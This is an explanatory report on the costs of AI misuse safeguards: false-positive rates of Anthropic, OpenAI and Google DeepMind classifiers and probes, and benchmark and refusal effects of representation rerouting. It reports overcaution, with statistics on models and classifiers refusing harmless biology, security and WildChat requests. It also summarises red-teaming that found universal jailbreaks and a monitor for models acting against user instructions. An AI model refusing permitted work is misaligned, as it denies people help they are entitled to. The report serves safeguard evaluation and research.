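| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, bug bounties, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
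| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis, security training | Allow |

The list makes it easier to interpret complaints from security researchers. Under Anthropic's definition, a programmer's debugging request that triggers the classifier is a false positive, but a request from a consultant hired to test a bank's defences is not, because Anthropic intends to block that work even when it is legitimate. A false-positive rate that followed these rules would therefore exclude the consultant's case. For users in such professions, the share of their work that the classifiers stop is more informative than the false-positive rate.

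### The biology revision in August

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. The company had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with advice from internal and external experts, then retrained it and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. In Anthropic's tests, the change reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85%.

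After the revision, users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Fable 5 still redirected requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, now to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% figure is a relative reduction, and the main text of Anthropic's announcement does not give the starting rate. The launch figure sets a loose upper limit. If fewer than 5% of sessions had any fallback, fewer than 5% had one for biology, and an 85% cut would leave fewer than 0.75% of sessions with one. This assumes that Anthropic's tests reflect real use and that the number of fallbacks per session did not change.

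False positives may have fallen by more than 85%, because that figure also counts fallbacks on requests that Anthropic still means to block. Suppose that 1,000 biology requests triggered a fallback before the revision and that 100 of them (an invented number) were dual-use research. An 85% reduction leaves 150 fallbacks. If all 100 dual-use requests are among them, fallbacks on harmless requests fell from 900 to 50, a 94% drop.

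The average reduction was 85%, but the users most affected by the restrictions, such as virologists, may see almost no change. The revision mostly helped people with everyday questions, who could have got good answers from many other models, and it left the restrictions on professional research largely in place. Anthropic acknowledges this gap and wants to close it by giving verified researchers wider access rather than opening dual-use biology to everyone.

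By September 2026, Anthropic counted biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, along with distillation and AI development. This was a large change from June, though it too depends on how the company defines a false positive. Cybersecurity, the other main category, was not on the list. The new biology classifier reached Anthropic's own apps and platform on 6 August, but customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it later.

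### The same restrictions on later models

Anthropic has since applied similar safeguards to a model outside the Fable series. Its help pages from autumn 2026, including Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, describe the following arrangement:

| Type of request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
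| Dual-use biology | Falls back to Opus 5 | No Fable-style fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Frontier AI development | Falls back to an Opus model | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Distillation | Falls back to an Opus model | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's because it is more capable in biology than Opus 5. A toxicologist who had avoided the interruptions by using an earlier Opus model would therefore face them again after upgrading to Opus 5.5. As long as Anthropic sets its safeguards by capability, people in the same professions are likely to face restrictions on each more capable model, even if the classifiers become more accurate.

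*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another article in The Batch, reports that cybersecurity requests trigger a fallback less often with Opus 5 than with Fable 5. Because Opus 5 uses the same kind of cascade as the 2026 classifiers, the difference probably comes more from which requests Anthropic chooses to flag than from a different kind of classifier.

The help page for the Fable series covers Fable 5 and 5.1 but predates Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show whether the newest model falls back on the same requests.

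Professionals can now get around the restrictions mainly by proving who they are. Life-science organisations can apply to a verification programme that gives them Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Security firms have a similar programme, but in autumn 2026 it did not yet include Opus 5.5, so verified firms that wanted fewer cybersecurity restrictions had to use Opus 5.

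## What other developers publish about the cost of their classifiers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use classifiers to limit misuse, but they report the costs differently from Anthropic, which gives inference overhead and flag rate. OpenAI mostly gives precision, recall and scores on sets of test questions. Google DeepMind gives error rates for several kinds of prompt and a cost relative to that of a language model classifier.

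### OpenAI's biology monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage monitor for ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and carries out tasks. The first stage is a fast classifier that only detects whether a text is about biology. If it is, a second model reasons about whether the user may see it. The monitor covers all the agent's traffic and checks each conversation turn at several points, including the user's message, calls to outside tools and the final answer.

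| Stage | What it has to recognise | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Recall is the share of the target content that a classifier catches. OpenAI tested the topic classifier on text resembling its production traffic, and set the threshold so that recall would be at least 95%. The two figures therefore give an estimate of how much work reaches the second stage:

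share escalated = share of traffic about biology × recall ÷ precision

With these values, the reasoning monitor has to check about 1.3 times the amount of text that is actually about biology. If 5% of traffic were about biology (an assumption), the monitor would check 6.5% of all traffic, including 1.8% of the traffic that isn't about biology.

The reasoning monitor's mistakes affect users directly. In the test, 35% of the texts it flagged were acceptable. The false-positive rate can't be calculated from this figure without knowing what share of the test examples was dangerous. If half were, the monitor wrongly flagged 46% of the acceptable ones, and if a tenth were, it wrongly flagged 5%. Neither rate would apply to ordinary questions, such as a student asking how cells divide, because the test was deliberately hard, with borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version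 of the monitor.

OpenAI states that it accepted lower precision to get high recall, and that its safeguards will sometimes block safe uses. Specialists it hired to attack the system reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed too cautious about harmless biology. The company gives no figures for the monitor's false-positive rate, delay or compute use.

### OpenAI's 2026 models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best model that July, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this can inconvenience harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The tenfold figure doesn't show how much harmless users are inconvenienced, since some of the increase could come from a lower threshold for blocking.

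GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the first OpenAI models with classifiers that work on the model's own activations, like Anthropic's probe. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when one of these classifiers fires, the system stops sending words to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the reply or lets it continue. A false alarm at the first stage therefore makes the user wait. An average would describe this delay badly. If the classifier paused 5% of replies for two seconds each (invented figures), the average delay would be a tenth of a second, but each reply would be delayed by either two seconds or not at all.

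OpenAI also has to train and tune these classifiers again for each release, because activation patterns differ between models.

OpenAI writes that it monitors all of Astra's tool-using traffic outside the company "with significant compute cost". This monitor checks for signs that the model is acting against its user's instructions, so this compute shouldn't be attributed to misuse classifiers. The monitor runs alongside the agent's work without delaying it, but a harmful action can happen before it intervenes.

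OpenAI is more specific about the compute it uses for testing. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it spent more than 700,000 hours of Nvidia A100 processor time, or the equivalent, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. One measured part of the same work for Astra took about 200,000 hours. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do the GPT-5.6 work. The compute needed for this kind of testing doesn't rise with traffic, so it is highest per user for developers with few users.

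The Astra card also includes several measurements of harmless or legitimate work that the safeguards blocked. One set comes from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which tested whether the guarded models refused dangerous biology requests and allowed benign ones. Another compares standard access with Daybreak Blue, a more permissive version for verified security defenders.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
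|---|---|---|
| Benign biology requests refused by the model alone (OpenAI's test) | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Benign biology requests refused with safeguards on (SecureBio's test) | 1% | 4.7% |
| Requests that SecureBio thought should be refused, and were | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Demonstration exploits completed with standard access | 5% | 2.4% |
| Demonstration exploits completed with Daybreak Blue | 90% | 92% |

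In SecureBio's results, the stricter settings stop more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. If 100 of every 100,000 biology requests were dangerous (an invented figure) and the rest resembled SecureBio's benign ones, Astra would stop about 17 more dangerous requests and 3,700 more harmless ones than GPT-5.6 Sol. This estimate may be too pessimistic if the test questions are closer to the boundary between harmless and dangerous than everyday ones are.

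The 4.7% also includes refusals by the model itself, and SecureBio counts a reply that avoids the question as a refusal. Subtracting the model's 2.2% wouldn't isolate the classifiers' share, because the two rates come from different questions.

The exploit figures are among the most informative that OpenAI has published on cost. Defenders write demonstration exploits, small programs that prove a security flaw can be used, to decide which flaws to fix first. Astra finished 2.4% of these tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, so it does almost none of this work for a defender without verification. As with Fable 5, a false-positive rate could leave out these blocked tasks, because the restriction is deliberate. For finding, analysing and patching flaws, OpenAI reports that Daybreak Blue raises completion to 100%.

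### Google DeepMind's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports errors in more detail. Google DeepMind researchers trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model, to recognise prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with language models, including Flash itself, that were instructed to classify the same prompts.

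The probe they selected did about as well as the language models at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. They also built a cascade in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Flash. Anthropic's probe only selects which exchanges get a second check, but this one can also flag a prompt by itself if its score is high enough. This saves some compute, but the probe's false positives may reach users.

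The researchers report that the cascade makes fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. That saving is hard to reconcile with the share of prompts passed to Flash, which they give as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Since the probe costs almost nothing, the cascade should cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every prompt if it passes on 8%, and about a thirty-third as much if it passes on 3%. The figures may refer to different mixtures of prompts.

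These fractions are relative to another classifier, so they are not inference overheads. The researchers note that monitoring all traffic with an equally capable model could double the cost of running the service. On that basis, the cascade would add 2% to 8% to the cost of running the service without monitoring. The low end is close to Anthropic's estimate for its own cascade, but this conversion is very rough.

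To set the probes' thresholds, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* combines several error rates into one:

combined error = sum of (weight × error rate) ÷ sum of weights

The weight is 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless questions about security. One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts counts as much as 10 points of missed attacks or 25 points of wrongly flagged security questions. The researchers chose these weights because real attacks are very rare and they consider it acceptable to flag a harmless security question occasionally. This is a sensible way to protect the average user, but it penalizes a probe only lightly for flagging harmless questions from people who work in security.

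### Very long prompts

The main technical difficulty was prompt length. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of computer code.

| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | Very long harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Very long attacks missed |
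|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The probe that averages over the whole prompt missed almost every long attack, a weakness that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already found at Anthropic. Their remedy, using the highest running average, caught nearly all of these attacks but also flagged more than an eighth of the harmless very long texts, because a text that long has many chances to produce a high score by accident.

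Inputs in Anthropic's Claude.ai sample averaged only about 19,000 tokens, so these false alarms might rarely occur in a chat product. A programming agent that reads a company's entire codebase would be more likely to trigger them.

The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned are important, and uses the highest average. It mostly avoids both problems. It also flagged fewer than half as many harmless security questions as Flash did. Judging from the percentages, though, the test seems to have had only about 149 questions, which would mean 10 mistakes for the probe and 21 for Flash.

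The alternative, training a probe directly on long prompts, had a slightly lower combined error (2.38% against 2.64%), but training cost 22 times as much. An inference overhead figure would not include that cost, which recurs whenever the probe needs retraining.

### Classifiers that other developers can use

OpenAI also offers classifiers for other companies' products. Its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two that anyone can download. The user supplies a written policy, and the model reasons about whether a text breaks it.

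On two public collections of labelled text, the models' F1 scores were between 79% and 83%. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 treats precision and recall alike, so it can't show whether a classifier tends to miss harmful text or to flag harmless text. On a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, a classifier with 75% precision and 92.7% recall has an F1 of 83% and wrongly flags 31% of the harmless texts. A classifier with those two values swapped has the same F1 but wrongly flags only 6%.

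OpenAI says the models are time- and compute-intensive but gives no figures for either. It says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples may perform better on complex risks. In its own products, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select which content a similar internal model checks, and sometimes runs that model in the background so users don't have to wait.

Unpublished false-positive rates matter less for a classifier that companies can download, because they can run it on their own harmless traffic and count the flags. They would have to do this anyway, since the rate depends on the policy each company writes.

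OpenAI's Moderation API checks text and images for content such as harassment, self-harm and sexual material. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for each category, ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. AUPRC summarises performance across all thresholds, but the service returns a yes-or-no flag that depends on a particular threshold. OpenAI gives neither that threshold nor the false-positive rate it produces. The service is free within certain limits, so an outside developer may pay nothing for the compute but still lose customers because of mistaken flags.

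### Why the figures can't be ranked

| System | Harmless requests stopped | Compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (2025) | No rate found; 35% of flags wrong on a hard test | Not found | Not found |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 4.7% of benign biology requests in SecureBio's test | "Significant" for the monitor of the model's own conduct | Reply pauses during a second check |
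| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) | No rate found; F1 scores only | Called intensive, without a figure | Called intensive, without a figure |
| OpenAI, Moderation API (2026) | No rate found; AUPRC only | Free to developers within limits | Not found |
| Google DeepMind, selected probe for Gemini (2026) | 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts; 6.7% of harmless security questions | Under 1/10,000 of a language model classifier | Not found |

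The 0.7% rate for Google's probe and the 4.7% rate for Astra's safeguards don't show which is more accurate, because they come from different tests. The probe looks for cyberattacks in ordinary programming prompts, while SecureBio asked biology questions and counted the model's own refusals. Google's rate for harmless security questions is more comparable, and it is higher than SecureBio's.

Even when the subject and the test prompts are the same, the choice of threshold can change the order. Google DeepMind's researchers repeated their experiment with a weight of 1 for missed attacks instead of 5. The selected probe design then gave these results:

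| | Missed attacks weighted 5 | Missed attacks weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Combined error | 2.64% | 0.88% |

False positives fell by about 70% and missed attacks nearly doubled. The combined error fell by two thirds, mostly because the formula now gave less weight to misses. Flash has no adjustable threshold in this setup and its errors were the same both times, but it dropped from first place to eighth. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* publishes both sets of results, so readers with different priorities can apply their own weights.

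A fair ranking would test every system on the same harmful and harmless prompts, at the same false-positive rate. Outsiders can supply the prompts, as SecureBio did, but only the developer can adjust the threshold of a safeguard that runs on its own servers.

### Should developers keep some figures secret?

OpenAI says its published account of Astra's safeguards summarizes an internal report, which contains further details that could help attackers. This concern is reasonable because attackers who know a classifier's weaknesses can target them, and those who can see its decisions can adjust an attack until it works.

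OpenAI's own tests indicate that the most useful information for finding weaknesses is a system's rules and its responses to individual requests, which average costs don't reveal. Before the launch of ChatGPT agent, the UK's AI Security Institute could read the monitor's reasoning and the text of its rules. OpenAI writes that this made it easier to find weaknesses, and the institute found seven universal attacks on early versions, which OpenAI then fixed. The private firms that tested Astra could see which stage of the system had blocked a request, and OpenAI says this let them search far more systematically.

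The inference overhead roughly indicates the classifier's size, which might interest a competitor but hardly helps anyone write a jailbreak. Users can time the delay themselves and estimate the false-positive rate by sending harmless requests. With 1,000 requests, they could estimate a true rate of 4.7% to within about 1.3 percentage points. Keeping such a figure secret mainly inconveniences customers who can't afford to run the test.

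The case for secrecy is stronger for the share of each type of attack that a classifier misses, because attackers can use those rates to decide where to start. Developers disagree about this risk, and Google DeepMind published miss rates for five kinds of attack, including one that got past its selected probe 42% of the time. For false-positive rates on narrow topics, the strength of the case is somewhere in between, since a very detailed list would help attackers map the boundary between allowed and blocked requests. A rate for virologists as a group would reveal much less and still give them the information they need.

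Secrecy about error rates also harms safety. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that when teams don't know the error rates of the classifiers they use to find child abuse images, they set thresholds wrongly, send human reviewers to the wrong material and sometimes give up on the tool. This applies most directly to products such as the Moderation API, which returns scores that customers can use to set thresholds. ChatGPT's users can't adjust its safeguards, but a laboratory choosing between models still needs to know how often each one's safeguards would interrupt its work.

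OpenAI already has most of what it needs to publish a flag rate. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would break OpenAI's harassment policy. If OpenAI ran its misuse classifiers on the same conversations, it could see how many the classifiers stop.

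## Representation rerouting and the small changes in benchmark scores

The main published drawback of representation rerouting is a change in benchmark scores. Zou and colleagues found that most scores moved by less than one point.

### The harmful set and the retain set

Zou and colleagues made the harmful examples by having a language model without safety restrictions write short requests and answers in many categories. They discarded any that closely resembled the requests in their attack tests. The retain set, which the model should process the same way after training, contained ordinary instructional conversations and examples from XSTest, a collection for measuring exaggerated refusals.

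Llama-3-8B already refuses most harmful requests, so if the training text starts with such a request, the model's activations may reflect its tendency to refuse rather than the writing of harmful content. The researchers therefore removed the request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer. They also added refusals to the retain set so that the training wouldn't damage the model's existing refusal behavior. They took neither step for Mistral-7B, which has had little refusal training.

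### The two losses

Training runs the same text through two copies of the model, the frozen original and the copy being trained, and compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. It then adjusts the copy being trained to reduce a number called the loss, which has two parts.

The rerouting loss applies to harmful text. If *h* is the original activation vector (a list of numbers) and *h*′ is the new one, then:

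rerouting loss = max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)), where cos(*h*, *h*′) = (*h* · *h*′) ÷ (‖*h*‖ × ‖*h*′‖)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Because the loss is cut off at zero, turning a vector past a right angle does not reduce it further.

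The retain loss applies to harmless text and is the distance between the two vectors:

retain loss = ‖*h* − *h*′‖

The retain loss is stricter than the rerouting loss because it penalises changes in the length of activations as well as their direction. The rerouting loss does not depend on their length, and Zou and colleagues found that activations on harmful text often became much larger after training.

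At step *t* of *T*, the total is:

loss = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) × rerouting loss + α(*t*/2*T*) × retain loss

The constant α was 10 for Llama-3-8B and 5 for Mistral-7B. For Llama, the weight on rerouting starts at almost 10, drops to 7.5 halfway through training and ends at 5, while the weight on retention rises from almost zero to 5. The retain loss is zero at the start because the two copies of the model are identical. The two losses can still have unequal influence when their weights are equal at the end, because the rerouting loss is a cosine and can't exceed 1, while the retain loss is a distance and can.

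When the researchers forced the trained model to begin a harmful reply, its activations differed sharply from the original model's at layer 10 and beyond. They hardly differed at layer 5, which comes before the targeted layers.

### Why the run-time overhead is nil

The training adjusts adapters rather than the original weights directly. An adapter is a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to an existing weight matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million numbers, and an adapter for it with an inner width of 16 has about 131,000, or 0.8% as many.

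After training, a developer can add each product to its weight matrix once and discard the adapter. The matrices stay the same size, so rerouting has no inference overhead in the sense that the model needs the same number of operations per token as before.

The 20 minutes on one graphics processor covers a single training run of 150 steps, with 16 examples in each batch. Finding good settings takes longer. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) spent 60 hours on sixteen processors, or 960 processor-hours, searching for settings for RepBend, a related method described in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*. A developer who copies published settings can skip most of this work.

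### Scores before and after

Zou and colleagues used six tests from a public leaderboard, each scored by the percentage of correct answers, and MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversational replies out of 10.

| Test | What it covers | Llama-3-8B before | After | Mistral-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 65.6 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 62.0 | 61.4 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
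| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 78.6 | 76.8 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 51.7 | 51.7 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 75.9 | 76.7 | 76.8 | 77.4 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 78.6 | 78.5 | 42.9 | 44.1 |
| **Average of the six** | | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |

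The paper summarises these results as a dip of less than 1%. That is true of both averages and both MT-Bench scores, but HellaSwag fell by more than 1% whether measured in points or relative to the original score. It dropped 1.8 points (2.3%) for Llama and 2.2 points (2.6%) for Mistral.

Mistral's average stayed at 65.4 because gains on other benchmarks, mostly 1.2 points on GSM8K, offset the loss on HellaSwag. Llama's average fell slightly less than the table indicates. Its six scores average 68.7 before rerouting and 68.35 after, a difference of 0.4 points.

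The researchers also applied rerouting to a version of Llama-3-8B for use in agents, and its score on a test of calling software functions rose from 74.8 to 76.0. A Mistral-based model that accepts images fell from 34.7 to 34.2 on MMMU, a test of understanding pictures and text together, and rose from 79.2 to 79.3 on a test of conversation about images. The researchers describe both of the image model's scores as within 0.5% of the original, which is correct in percentage points, but the drop on MMMU is 1.4% of the original score.

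### Which changes are larger than chance

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, and a different sample would have given slightly different scores. The standard error of a change in score is the square-root part of the formula for refusals on Claude.ai, with the two refusal rates replaced by the scores before and after rerouting, and *n* by the number of questions. A change of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance alone. MMLU has about 14,000 questions and HellaSwag about 10,000.

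| Model and test | Change in points | Standard error | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | −0.6 | 0.57 | 1.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | −0.2 | 0.59 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, HellaSwag | −1.8 | 0.59 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | −2.2 | 0.52 | 4.2 |

By this calculation, the MMLU changes are within the noise. The 95% interval for Llama runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.5, so the result is compatible with no loss or with a loss almost three times as large as reported.

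The HellaSwag losses are unlikely to be due to chance. Chance alone would produce at least one difference of three standard errors among the table's twelve comparisons only about 3% of the time, and here there are two, on the same test and in the same direction. Mistral's gain on GSM8K, which has only about 1,300 questions, is less than one standard error.

Because both versions of each model answered the same questions, a paired comparison would again be more sensitive. Llama's 0.6-point drop is a net loss of about 84 correct answers. A paired test would find this significant if fewer than about 1,850 answers, or 13% of the total, had changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. So few changes are quite possible after only 150 steps of extra training. Publishing both sets of answers would show whether the drop is significant.

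MT-Bench has 80 questions, with two replies each. Llama's drop of 0.05 equals losing one point on 8 of the 160 replies, which is too little to conclude anything from.

### What MMLU can miss

An MMLU question has four possible answers, and testers commonly score it by checking which of the four letters the model gives the highest probability. This method tests only one token of output, so a fault that appears only after several sentences, or only when the model has to keep track of a calculation, can't affect the result.

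Most of the benchmark questions have little to do with the harmful content that rerouting targets. Rerouting is most likely to damage harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, and few answers to questions about law or European history do.

Severe damage to a single subject can barely change the average. If rerouting removed all of the model's knowledge of one of the 57 subjects, leaving it to guess, its score in that subject would fall from about 65.6% to 25%, but the overall score would fall by only 0.7 points. That is close to the 0.6 points Llama lost, and only slightly more than the standard error. There is no evidence that this happened, but the overall score doesn't rule it out. Scores for each subject could settle the question, because a typical subject has about 250 questions, enough to make a 40-point drop obvious.

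RepBend can cause damage that MMLU mostly misses. It resembles rerouting, but pushes activations on harmful text as far from the originals as it can instead of stopping at a right angle. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested the published RepBend version of Llama-3-8B in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*. The RepBend version scored 3.5 points lower than the original model on MMLU, but 26 points lower on GSM8K (49% instead of 75%). In some of the printed examples, the model starts a harmless math problem about insects or wolves correctly and then produces meaningless syllables.

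Yousefpour and colleagues had found a drop of only 1.5 points on GSM8K. Judging from their scores, they appear to have used 200 questions, which is too few for a precise result but doesn't explain such a large gap. The two teams may have prompted the model differently or tested different versions of it. Neither team's MMLU score would have given a developer much warning of the larger drop on GSM8K.

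Simko and colleagues ran the same check on the two rerouted models that Zou and colleagues had released, and GSM8K scores rose by 0.1 points for Llama and 2.4 for Mistral.

### Training choices that change the scores

The small losses also depend on how the developer balances capability against robustness. When Zou and colleagues left the refusal examples out of Llama's retain set, the average success rate of six kinds of attack fell from 2.5% to 0.6%. But the model's MT-Bench score also fell from 8.0 by at least 0.3 points, several times the 0.05 points that the published version lost.

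The experiment shows that a retain set has to cover more than ordinary conversation. The developer also wants to keep the model's refusals, which occur in the same contexts as the harmful text. Without examples of refusals, training can change how the model handles those contexts, and some of that change evidently carried over into ordinary replies.

For Mistral, the researchers also tried an older loss function that pushes activations on harmful text towards a random direction. With it, attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 7.0% for rerouting, but the MT-Bench score was 7.1 instead of 7.5. A developer who cared more about blocking attacks than about conversation quality might prefer the older loss function and would then report a larger drop in benchmark score.

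Further training can also hide a loss caused by rerouting. Zou and colleagues combined circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations to make a version of Llama-3-8B called Cygnet, which beat the original on MT-Bench and matched or beat it on all six leaderboard tests. These results don't show that rerouting alone leaves scores unharmed, since the other methods may have raised them by more than rerouting lowered them.

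### Later tests of the same method

Several teams have since repeated the measurements, usually to compare rerouting with their own methods. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which presents a method for preserving a model's refusals during later fine-tuning, still describes rerouting among its baselines. The models in the original tests are now old and small, and the largest model in the repeat tests below has 14 billion weights.

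Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained their own rerouted models in *X-Boundary*. For most of these models, they added harmful training material designed to counter attacks spread over several messages. The next table gives the change in MMLU score in every test.

| Tested by | Rerouted models | Change in MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Original Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B versions | −0.6, −0.2 |
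| Simko and colleagues | The same two, as released | −0.15, −0.10 |
| Yousefpour and colleagues | The same two, as released | −0.12, −0.10 |
| Yousefpour and colleagues | Retrained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B | −0.15, −0.21 |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, without the added material | −0.17, −0.06, −0.07 |
| Lu and colleagues | The same three and Qwen2.5-14B, with the added material | −0.64, −0.07, −0.05, −0.42 |

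None of these changes is significant by the unpaired formula, but all fifteen are losses, across eleven rerouted models, and noise alone should have produced some gains. The tests share questions and starting models, so they aren't fifteen independent confirmations. The pattern still suggests that rerouting usually causes a real but very small loss on MMLU, most often between 0.05 and 0.2 points. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the added material also sharply increased refusals of harmless prompts, which MMLU scores hardly reflect.

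Simko and colleagues did not reproduce the larger loss on HellaSwag. They measured drops of only 0.29 points for Llama and 0.43 for Mistral, both less than one standard error. However, their scores for the original models are about 20 points lower than those of Zou and colleagues, so they must have run the test differently, perhaps without worked examples or without correcting for the length of the possible endings. The larger loss is therefore probably not a sampling fluke, but it may depend on how the test is run.

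For Mistral, Yousefpour and colleagues list a fall in the coding score from 37.19 to 19.63, which is probably a misprint. The rerouted model's listed scores on the eight tests average 56.9, but the published average is 58.93. The neighbouring column, for a Mistral model trained in a different way, lists a coding score of 35.73, and its published average doesn't match its scores either. Swapping the two coding scores makes both averages match. The rerouted model's coding score would then have fallen by 1.5 points, well within the noise on a test with only 164 problems.

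Other results support this reading. The version of Mistral that Yousefpour and colleagues rerouted themselves scored 38.57, slightly above the original. On the same coding problems, Lu and colleagues' rerouted Mistral solved two fewer than the original. Their rerouted Qwen2.5-7B solved one fewer than its original, Llama-3-8B one more and Qwen2.5-14B five more.

The results on harder reasoning tasks are slightly more concerning. Yousefpour and colleagues found that all four rerouted models they tested lost 1.3 to 2.2 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that were once difficult for language models. The scores are consistent with a sample of 1,080 questions, in which case each loss would be about one standard error or less. They also found that the two released models scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the originals on MT-Bench, a somewhat larger drop than Zou and colleagues had found.

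### Reasoning models and long answers

Reasoning models write out thousands of tokens of working before they answer, so a hidden fault has many more chances to appear. Lu and colleagues applied representation rerouting to two small reasoning models, which DeepSeek had made by training Llama and Qwen models on the output of its larger model R1.

| Test | Llama-based model, before and after | Qwen-based model, before and after |
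|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 50.0, 46.7 | 53.3, 46.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 50.0, 47.0 | 49.0, 47.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.0, 40.7 | 39.8, 39.3 |

The drops in mathematics and science are larger than any of the MMLU changes, but those tests have few questions. AIME has 30, so the two models answered one and two fewer correctly. The GPQA scores are consistent with a set of 198 questions, on which the models answered six and four fewer correctly. The standard error of the difference in GPQA scores is about five points. An unpaired test would need about 4,300 questions for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of three points.

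Rerouting also gave these models little protection. The Llama-based one complied with 55.4% of plainly harmful requests before training and 52.8% after. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may represent harmful content differently. A developer would presumably have to train harder to make rerouting work on such a model, and the scores in the table don't show how that would affect its benchmark performance.

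Answer length also affects running costs, since a model that costs the same per token is more expensive to run if it writes more. The rerouted Qwen-based model used 14% more tokens on AIME, an average of about 12,600 instead of 11,000. It used 2% to 3% fewer on the other two tests, and the length of the Llama-based model's answers changed by 2% or less on all three. With only 30 AIME questions, the 14% increase could easily be chance, but it would add meaningfully to running costs if it also occurred in ordinary traffic.

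## Refusals and broken replies after representation rerouting

Rerouting barely changes MMLU scores, but rerouted models refuse more harmless requests. Zou and colleagues report the increase in an appendix. They selected 500 non-toxic English requests that WildChat users had sent to GPT-4 and measured the share each model refused.

| Model | Refusal rate | Requests refused, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
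| Llama-3-8B, original | 2.2% | 11 |
| Llama-3-8B, rerouted | 6.2% | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 2.0% | 10 |
| Mistral-7B, rerouted | 3.4% | 17 |
| Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | 10.6% | 53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.6% | 103 |

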